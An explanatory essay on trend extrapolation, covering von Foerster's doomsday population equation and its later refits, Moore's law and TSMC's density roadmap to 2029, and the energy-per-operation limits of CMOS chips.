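The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. For most of that time, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* puts population ahead of the formula as late as 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

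But the formula closely matched the real population in 1993 only because the two curves happened to be crossing. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until November 2026, or 2.9% a year in 1993, while the real population was growing by about 1.5%. The two growth rates had already crossed in the 1970s, when the real one was falling and the formula's was still rising. Johansen and Sornette put the real peak at 2.1% in 1970, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts it at 2.3% in 1963. Either way, someone comparing only the totals would have noticed the failure almost two decades later than someone comparing the growth rates.

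### More people, more ideas

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth because more animals compete for the same food, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, eventually making humanity in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should play better, so the growth rate should rise with the size of the population.

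That story was plausible, but it didn't explain why the growth rate should rise in proportion to N rather than, say, its square root. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) sets out its two steps.

The first step comes from Thomas Malthus. Total output G depends on technology T and on the number of people N:

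G = rTN^α

Here r is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Since land is fixed, output per person falls as N rises. Population grows while output per person is above a subsistence level g, and shrinks when it is below. Kremer assumed that this adjustment is immediate, so N always sits at the level that technology can support:

N^(1−α) = rT/g

It follows that whenever technology grows by 1%, population grows by 1/(1−α)%.

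The second step concerns inventors. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

(dT/dt)/T = bN

where b is a constant. Combining the two steps gives

dN/dt = [b/(1−α)] × N²

This is the growth equation with k = 1. A population ten times as large has ten times as many inventors, so its technology and its size both grow at ten times the percentage rate. Because that rate applies to ten times as many people, the population adds a hundred times as many people each year.

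The obvious objection is that the world's people did not form one population until recently. Tasmania, with about 4,000 inhabitants, had no contact with Eurasia for thousands of years and gained nothing from inventions made there. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific, where crops, the wheel and ironworking spread. Groups like the Tasmanians were too small to affect the total. This reasonably defends the broad trend, but iron took centuries to cross the belt, whereas in Kremer's equations every invention spreads everywhere immediately.

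### What broke the loop

In the loop, people produce ideas, and ideas support more people. In Kremer's basic model, any gain in output goes to supporting more people, who are no richer than before. This stopped holding in the twentieth century, when much of the gain became higher income and richer families had fewer children. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to Kurier. IBTimes UK attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, better education and more paid work for women, and the move to cities. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

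World population growth began to slow well before it reached any physical or biological limit. Between 1900 and 2000, according to Nautilus, population rose from 1.6 to 6.1 billion and grain production from 400 million to 1.9 billion tonnes, so grain per person increased by about a quarter. Growth peaked at a little over 2% a year, which was below the fastest rate at which people can reproduce, since some countries were then growing by more than 3%. The formula would eventually have reached that biological limit, because it requires growth of 14% a year by 2020.

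Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady. They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and bring families down to slightly more than two children. They expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate has since fallen to a little under half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Some governments restricted births, but much of the fall came from decisions that families made for themselves.

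Accounts differ on how seriously they meant the forecast. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. On this reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to urge people to act before scarce resources forced them to. But SciTechDaily recounts that when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the three authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. They may well have believed in the equation without expecting the outcome it predicted.

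If Kremer's mechanism is right, slower population growth also stops technology from accelerating. Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. AI might restore the feedback loop by turning money into researchers.

### A date that keeps moving

For a hyperbola with k = 1, the inverse of population, 1/N, falls along a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Two readings are enough to draw the line. If population was N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, the date is

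t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

Applied to the years in which population passed each billion, and to the 2023 figure, the formula gives the following dates.

| Readings | Years left after the second reading | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 and 1927 | 123 | 2050 |
| 1927 and 1960 | 66 | 2026 |
| 1960 and 1974 | 42 | 2016 |
| 1974 and 1987 | 52 | 2039 |
| 1987 and 1999 | 60 | 2059 |
| 1999 and 2023 | 70 | 2093 |

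The population figures for 1927 and 1960 alone are enough to reproduce von Foerster's year, 2026. The projected date would not change if growth were truly hyperbolic, and would move one year later each year if growth were exponential. Since 1974 it has moved later by more than a year each year, so growth has been slower than exponential for about half a century.

Analysts who kept fitting hyperbolas to the whole record therefore found later dates. Johansen and Sornette, using population data up to 1998, arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, but the data alone barely constrained the date. Setting the date of infinity at 2030, 2040 or 2050 captured the acceleration in each case, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, compared with von Foerster's 0.99. When they estimated the date from the data as well, they got 2078 and an exponent of about 1.9. To narrow the range, they added oscillations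 around the trend that get shorter as the singularity approaches. Such oscillations occur in some physical systems near a breaking point, but they also add parameters, which improve almost any fit. Johansen and Sornette were encouraged to find the same date in world output and share prices, but they acknowledged that population growth had been slowing since 1970 and suggested that the change of regime might already have begun.

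A high correlation does not prevent this problem. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two curves to population from the year 1 to 1973. A simple hyperbola explained 99.91% of the variance and reached infinity in 2014. A hyperbola with a squared denominator explained 99.63% and reached infinity in 2065. The latest and largest values dominate these percentages, as they did with the raw time horizons, so any curve with a similar rise at the end will explain more than 99% of the variance.

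Hyperbolas fitted to world output have the same problem, and they reach infinity earlier. The squared hyperbola fitted output up to 1973 best, and it reached infinity on 23 July 2005. The simple hyperbola reached it in 1987 and still explained 99.56% of the variance. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a more careful model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. It treats growth as partly random, so that a lucky or unlucky century changes later growth, and it gives a range of dates with a median of 2047. Roodman also regarded infinite output as impossible, and took the date as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable.

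### A peak in place of infinity

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, replotted the population data as 1/N against time, where N is the population. Physicists often do this with quantities that seem to be heading for infinity, because a straight line toward zero is easier to judge by eye than a steepening curve.

On Yakovenko's account, population growth did not follow a single law for two thousand years. It was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then sped up gradually. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity only in 3130. Around 1700 the line for 1/N, where N is population, became about four times steeper, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The steeper line reaches zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030.

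This undermines one of the more striking claims in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. But both rulers would have needed to know that the equation was right. A good fit to the data before 1700 would have put Elizabeth's prediction off by more than a thousand years, and she could not have told from those data that the slope was about to change.

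After 2000 the points for 1/N clearly bend away from the line and stay above zero. To describe this, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is about 263 billion person-years. Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is almost a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term vanishes, and N peaks at C/32, or 8.23 billion. The curve then comes down as steeply as it went up. It returns to 5.8 billion in 2062, the level it had in 1998, with population shrinking by about 1.6% a year.

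By the UN's count, population has already passed this peak, four years early. That alone isn't decisive, because Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The curve's growth rate is a more serious problem. It is about 1.4% a year in 1970 and peaks at about 1.6% in the late 1990s, whereas real growth was already above 2% by 1970 and had slowed a great deal by the 1990s. The curve matches total population well from 1700 to 2023 even though it puts the turning point in growth about three decades late. This also weakens Yakovenko's explanation of the slowdown, that growth had reached a natural limit set by the human lifespan. In the formula, population cannot take less than 64 years to grow by a factor of e, but at the real peak rate of 2.1% it would take about 48.

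Forecasts that count people by age give a much later peak. The UN projects about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. According to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believe fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026. They still expect the population to grow until around 2056, when it would peak near 9 billion. Growth continues for a time after such a fall because the generations now reaching parenthood are larger than the older ones dying.

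A curve fitted to the total contains none of this. Johansen and Sornette defended the use of totals by analogy with materials under stress, where the combined signal of many small cracks predicts failure better than any single crack does. The analogy fails for population because most of the people who will become parents in the next twenty years are already alive, and demographers can count them. The UN has still had to lower its projections. When the world had 7.3 billion people, the UN expected 11.2 billion by 2100. Yakovenko expects further cuts and accepts that the population peak may come a decade or two after 2030, but even a peak in 2050 would be more than thirty years earlier than the UN projects.

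The descent after 2030 has even less support, because there are no data for that period. It follows from the choice of formula, and other formulas that match the same hyperbola in the past give different futures. The physicist Sergei Kapitza smoothed the growth in people per year instead of the population itself, which turns the singularity into a plateau. With Yakovenko's values for C and the 32 years, the plateau would be at about 26 billion. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it requires the yearly increase to peak on the date of the singularity, and the increase had already peaked by 2000. That is a fair test, but it became possible only after growth had slowed. In a more general version of Yakovenko's equations, population overshoots and then settles at about 440 million, about 95% below the peak, though Yakovenko does not offer this as a forecast.

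So the same hyperbola can be followed by a plateau, a gentle decline or something close to a collapse. In 1960 the curve reliably showed that growth could not keep accelerating in the same way until 2026. Whether famine, crowding or smaller families would stop the acceleration depended on facts about food and fertility that were not in the 24 estimates.

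## Transistors per chip from 1965 to the 2029 roadmap

Moore made two forecasts for chips. He made the first by extending a line on a graph, as the population formula had done. For the second, he looked at what was causing the growth and correctly predicted that it would slow.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, used the trend to predict how many components a chip should have if each one is to cost as little as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of a chip over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. If each component has a small chance d of ruining the chip, the cost per component is proportional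 to

e^(dn) / n

where n is the number of components. This is lowest when n = 1/d, so cleaner manufacturing makes larger chips worthwhile. Moore put the cheapest size at 50 components in 1965 and expected it to double every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by a factor of ten by 1970.

Over the next ten years, complexity did roughly double every year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

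| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Better circuits and devices | 100 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| All three together | 64,000 | 16 | 1.0 |

Moore saw no reason for the first two sources to slow down soon. The third was nearly exhausted, because designers had already removed most of the wasted space between components. The newest memory chips packed components so tightly that he expected at most another factor of four. The first two sources alone give a doubling about every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress works the same way.

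Moore denied ever having given the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he attributes it to Dave House, an Intel executive who was estimating computer performance. House combined a doubling of complexity every two years with faster transistors. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 requires transistor speed to double about every six years. Much of that improvement in speed disappeared in the mid-2000s with the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors used proportionally less power.

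"Moore's law" can refer to the number of transistors on a chip, their density, their cost or the performance of the computer, which have all changed at different rates. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) covers Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. After the early 1970s, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 25 months, but density doubled only every 33 months. The difference comes from chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years.

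### What has become hard to shrink

In a transistor, the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. The gate has to be close to the channel without touching it, so a thin insulating layer separates them. If this layer is thin enough, electrons can cross it by quantum tunnelling, and the chance of this rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner. If the channel is very short, current can also leak through it when the transistor is off. The research centre imec lists both effects in *Is Moore's law dead?* and notes that they waste energy and produce heat.

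Small transistors also vary more. Manufacturers add atoms of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, and the number that lands in each transistor is partly random. If the average is N atoms, the typical variation is about √N, which is 1% of the average for 10,000 atoms but 10% for 100. This variation matters because a chip with billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work.

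Halving every dimension of a wire doubles its resistance, because the wire is half as long but has only a quarter of the cross-section. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls by half. The wire's delay depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, so it stays the same even if the transistors at each end become faster.

Memory cells have been particularly slow to shrink. Memory density rose only 6% and then 11% in recent generations of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, according to Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (2026). But the company expects a gain of 28% from a process called A14, which is due in 2028. It plans to present a memory cell smaller than 0.017 square micrometres at a conference in December 2026, according to ITHome's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026).

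### TSMC's roadmap to 2029

The main response to leakage is a new shape of transistor. In the previous design, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This lets the gate shut off the current more reliably in a short channel. TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* describes N2 as TSMC's first process with such transistors. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*.

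Chipmakers are also changing the wiring. Chips normally carry power and signals through the same layers of metal above the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power lines underneath, which leaves more room for signal wires and allows thicker power lines with less resistance. Intel already does this in its 18A process, and TSMC will start with A16.

TSMC plans to introduce the following processes:

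| Process | Volume production | Logic density compared with N2 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | – | Gate-all-around transistors |
| A16 | 2027 | – | Backside power |
| A14 | 2028 | 20–25% higher | Improved gate-all-around transistors |
| A13 | 2029 | About 30% higher | A14 made 3% smaller in each direction |
| A12 | 2029 | – | A14 with backside power |

TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that A16 has already slipped from 2026 to 2027. TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would bring a gain of more than 20% over N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are 23% for A14 and 30% for A13, measured against an improved version of N2.

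Density would rise much faster if the process names gave the actual sizes of the parts. TSMC calls N2 a 2-nanometre process and A14 a 1.4-nanometre process, and a shrink from 2 to 1.4 nanometres would roughly double density, since (2/1.4)² is about 2.

The doubling time follows from the density gain r over t years:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln r

At a gain of 23% in just under three years, logic density would double in a little less than ten years, and at a gain of 30% in just under four, it would double in slightly more than ten. Allowing for the range of published figures, it is on course to double in about nine to eleven years. At Moore's pace of doubling every two years, it would rise fourfold between N2 and A13.

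Intel plans to increase density somewhat faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, Intel's 14A process should be 1.3 times as dense as 18A and may reach volume production in 2028. At that rate, density would double every seven or eight years.

After A12, TSMC will probably stack the transistors themselves. Modern logic uses two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, reports that TSMC now seems likely to skip an intermediate design and go straight to placing one type on top of the other, and that it has already built a working memory cell this way. At best, this would halve the area of each pair, doubling transistor density once. Doubling it again this way would require more layers.

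### More silicon in each package

Density now rises slowly, but the number of transistors in a package is still rising fast. A package is the finished unit that a computer maker buys, and it can hold many chips. A lithography machine can print only a limited area, known as a reticle, in one exposure, so engineers get past this limit by placing several chips side by side on a shared base.

TSMC (2026) makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 in 2028. The larger package would hold about ten big computing chips and twenty stacks of memory. The area would grow by a factor of 2.5 in two years, doubling about every 18 months, so by this measure chip makers are still keeping up with Moore's law.

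But a package with 2.5 times as much silicon costs more to make and needs more power and cooling. Shrinking transistors makes room for more of them on the same silicon. Moore also counted larger chips as a source of growth, but in his data they accounted for only about a quarter of the doublings.

The size of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories make chips, also limits this kind of growth. TSMC expects a system of 40 reticles in 2029, which is less than three doublings from the present size and would take up much of a wafer. A year before making that forecast, it had planned volume production of its wafer-sized system for 2027. The start-up Cerebras has already built a single chip the size of a wafer, with 1.2 trillion transistors, according to Burg and Ausubel. Once a unit fills a wafer, designers who want more silicon in it will have to stack it.

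TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 chips in 2029, with connections between the chips 4.5 micrometres apart, or about 49,000 per square millimetre. A14 memory, with six transistors in each standard cell, will have more than 350 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 7,000 for each connection. Two stacked chips are therefore much less closely connected than neighbouring parts of one chip. Heat from the lower chip also has to escape through or around the upper one.

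### Waves within the exponential

A slow decade could be the end of the trend or a pause before the next technology. Burg and Ausubel took the densest chip of each year, and their data contain several such pauses. They compared three models of the data: an exponential whose rate changes once, a sum of two S-curves, and a sum of six. They scored each with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

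| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | −26 |
| Two S-curves | −40 |
| Six S-curves | −46 |

In each of the six waves, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to inventions such as the silicon gate (around 1971) and printing with deep ultraviolet light (in the 1990s).

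New waves kept overall growth close to exponential, as new components do in Ge and colleagues' model. From the top of the first wave to the top of the sixth, density rose by 5.7 orders of magnitude. The midpoints of those two waves are 42 years apart, which gives an average doubling time of about 2.2 years. The pace fell after the first two waves but did not keep falling.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made this argument for computing as a whole. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and each technology took over as the previous one slowed down. Kurzweil also argues that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson likewise describes CMOS, the technology used in today's chips, as one S-curve in a longer series. He adds that neither the Great Depression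 nor the world wars changed the long-term trend much.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis disagrees. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves that together formed one S-curve. Modis also proposes using the length of the individual waves to tell how far the larger curve has progressed, since they should be longest near its midpoint and get shorter towards the end.

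Burg and Ausubel's waves don't get shorter. The first five each took between five and eight years to rise from 10% to 90% of their height, and the sixth took 9.5 years. By Modis's rule, the larger curve had therefore not passed its midpoint by about 2008. Modis himself applied the rule to the intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows, which are probably weak evidence about transistors, and estimated that growth there would end by the late 2020s.

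Modis also forecast that the number of transistors per microprocessor would rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about three billion transistors, so the ceiling would be below 25 billion. Burg and Ausubel mention a Xilinx chip with 35 billion, which was on the market by 2021. It was a programmable logic chip rather than a microprocessor, so the comparison is imperfect, but the ceiling was clearly too low for large chips in general. Modis correctly predicted that growth would slow but misjudged the level at which it would stop, as often happens when people fit S-curves.

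Burg and Ausubel propose a higher ceiling. In what they call a speculative leap, they fitted one large S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves, and it levels off after one or possibly two more waves. The sixth wave ended at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. If each further wave brought a tenfold increase, the ceiling would be between 100 million and a billion. A14's memory, with more than 350 million, will already be within that range, although the whole-chip average is lower. At the roadmap's pace, going from 350 million to a billion would take about fifteen years.

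### A longer record that bends upward

Over more than a century, the growth rate of information technology performance has risen. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They fitted the family of curves described by the earlier growth equation and found hyperbolic growth in all six, with k above zero by a statistically significant amount.

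On such a curve, the doubling time shrinks by k × ln 2 years every year. With k = 0.1, that is about 25 days a year, which is easy to miss over a decade but adds up to almost seven years over a century. The dates when the curves reached infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but all the differences were small. The data rule out a single exponential but don't show whether growth accelerated continuously or changed pace once. The economist William Nordhaus, whom they cite, found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War. If he is right, Jurvetson was wrong to treat the trend as independent of the war.

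These results are compatible with the slowdown in chips. Much of the upward bend comes from replacing gears and vacuum tubes with electronics that improve much faster. One such change makes a century of data look hyperbolic, even if the newer technology improves exponentially or is already slowing down. Another acceleration would need a successor that improves faster than silicon did at its best.

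### How trend forecasts have performed

A close fit to the past is poor evidence about the future, as the population curves showed. A better test is to make a forecast using only the earlier data and compare it with the later data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes such a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts for processors from 1970 to 2014. All the later counts, up to 2018, fell within the predicted range. This was a fairly easy test, however, because Moore's law predicts only two doublings in four years.

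Larger tests cover many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two performed almost equally well. If production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, and the two laws make the same prediction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

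If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same pace under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. It's hard to tell from past data which law is right, because production of most of these technologies kept growing.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain such forecasts should be and tested the answer on 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A bad year therefore shifts the whole future path, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit the next year returns to the old line. If σ is the typical size of a shock and a forecaster has m past yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is

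σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. When the trend is estimated from 20 past changes, the second term becomes larger than the first after 20 years. A technology is therefore hard to predict over several decades even if its underlying trend never changes.

Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for shocks that persist from one year to the next, and the errors it predicted then matched those of the actual forecasts. Some of the 53 technologies had changed trend abruptly, but such breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The sample may be too favourable, since people are more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed.

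The model also casts doubt on the six waves. Burg and Ausubel rejected an exponential partly because the data stayed above or below the line for years at a time. Accumulating shocks produce runs like these even without S-curves. Chip makers introduce new processes every few years, which turns even steady progress into steps.

The same formula can test whether TSMC's roadmap is a real break from the trend. If density rises tenfold in six years and then stays flat for three, its logarithm grows by about 0.26 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. At the older doubling time of 33 months, density would multiply by 2.7 in four years, compared with 1.3 on the roadmap. Given that standard deviation and 40 past yearly changes, the shortfall is almost exactly two standard errors. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and more often if slow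 years tend to follow one another.

The roadmap alone therefore suggests a real slowdown but does not prove it. Other evidence strengthens the case. SemiWiki reports that N2 was only about 15% denser than TSMC's earlier N3E process for chips that mix logic, memory and analogue circuits, so slow growth began before 2025. Leakage, wiring and cost are also known to slow growth.

### The rising price of each doubling

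Moore's first forecast was about the cheapest size for a chip, and cost may end the trend. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, which says that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If a factory processes the same number of wafers, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years when density doubles every two years, but doubles about every seven years when density doubles only every ten. Factories that process more wafers can offset some of this increase, but imec acknowledges that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper.

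The newest lithography machines cost about $400 million each, according to Clubic (2026). TSMC has so far declined to buy them for production and plans to make A13 and A12 with its existing equipment, while Intel has installed them for 14A. Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung can still make the most advanced chips.

Burg and Ausubel write that each new wave of shrinking also needed exponentially growing investment in research and development. Steady growth in density therefore doesn't mean that the next doubling will be as easy as the last. If each doubling takes more research than the one before, growth slows when research budgets stop rising, even if no physical limit is near. Budgets can't outgrow the economy for ever, as Moore showed by projecting industry revenue against world GDP.

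In 2021 Burg and Ausubel suggested that AI might create a market large enough to pay for the next wave. That demand has arrived, and TSMC cites it as the reason for its larger packages. So far the money has gone mainly to more silicon, while logic density in the roadmap grows by about 7% a year.

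## Energy per operation and the floor for today's kind of chip

Larger packages need more power because every transistor that switches turns some electrical energy into heat. The less energy each operation takes, the more computing a chip can do with a given amount of power. Engineers measure this efficiency in FLOP per joule. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a joule is the energy a one-watt chip uses in a second. For decades, efficiency improved almost automatically whenever transistors shrank.

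### Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when a chip maker shrinks a transistor in every dimension and lowers its voltage by the same factor. Switching a transistor on means charging its gate, which behaves like a tiny capacitor. Charging and discharging the gate once uses CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Halving every length halves C, so if V also halves, the energy falls to an eighth.

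The smaller transistor draws a quarter of the power, even when it switches twice as often. Four of them fit into the space of one old transistor, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. The last column below shows what happens if the voltage stays the same.

| When every length halves | Voltage also halves | Voltage stays the same |
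|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching cycle | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Switching cycles per second | 2 | 2 |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 4 | 4 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 4 |

Around 2005 chip makers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, because transistors never switch off completely. A transistor turns on at a gate voltage called the threshold. Below it, the current falls at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage at room temperature. To keep a transistor fast on a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too, and each 60-millivolt cut lets at least ten times as much current leak through. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micron features to about 10% at a tenth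 of a micron. Chips still run at about 0.7 volts. Faster clocks would have overheated them, so chip makers largely stopped raising clock speeds and added more processors working in parallel.

Koomey's law, named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the energy efficiency of whole computers has improved. Operations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. The earlier pace multiplies efficiency by about 80 in a decade, and the later one by about 14. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on modern AI chips.

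### The least energy a CMOS operation can use

Ho and colleagues estimated how far the energy per operation can fall with CMOS. They considered arithmetic on four-bit numbers, a very short format that is precise enough for some AI programs, and included the energy used to switch transistors, charge wires and supply leakage.

The switching energy per operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. Landauer's bound, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is far too little for a reliable switch. Thermal noise can push a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is 2⁻ⁿ when the barrier is n times Landauer's bound. Noise would flip the bit half the time at the bound, and about once in a thousand tries at ten times the bound.

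A large chip has to do much better than that. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, the chip needs an energy barrier of about 92 times Landauer's bound to keep errors to one a year. Ordinary circuits lose this energy as heat at every switch. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and exclude reversible chips, which could recover much of this energy.

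The estimate of the minimum number of switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. Sixteen gates combine each bit of one number with each bit of the other, and twelve adders sum the results. Together, the gates and adders use about 300 transistors. In a typical circuit only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches.

Real chips also need transistors to fetch instructions and direct data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve those operations, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. Ho and colleagues therefore set the upper end of the range at 3,000 switches. The middle values of both ranges (on a logarithmic scale, like all middle values here) give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

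Wires add a similar amount. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V stores ½CV² in it and loses the same amount as heat. The stored energy also turns into heat when the wire discharges, so a full cycle dissipates CV², just as for a gate.

The capacitance of a wire is about 2 picofarads per centimetre and has hardly changed since at least 2007. Making wires thinner or spacing them farther apart would lower it, but thinner wires would slow the signal and wider spacing would make the chip larger. A better insulator between the wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most, because silica has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Transistors kept getting smaller while the total length of wire on a chip grew to kilometres. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, wires accounted for about half of the switching power by 2004, and Ho and colleagues think wires now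 probably account for most of it.

The energy used also rises with the distance data must travel. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives figures for an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules, while reading one such number took 5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and 640 from external memory.

To estimate the limit, Ho and colleagues assume that the wire charged per switch shrinks from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and that the voltage falls to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, too small a difference for complex circuits. The middle values of these ranges give about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, almost the same as for switching. This estimate covers mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit,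 so a chip that often reads from external memory would use more energy per operation.

Leakage once looked like the largest problem. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamps, as in older designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts, about three quarters of the chip's rated power. The fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s leak so much less that the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the total.

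It still restricts the voltage. At 0.1 volts, even an ideal transistor carries at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off. A transistor that hardly leaks at that voltage therefore also passes very little current when on, so it switches slowly. A fast chip probably can't run at the bottom of the voltage range.

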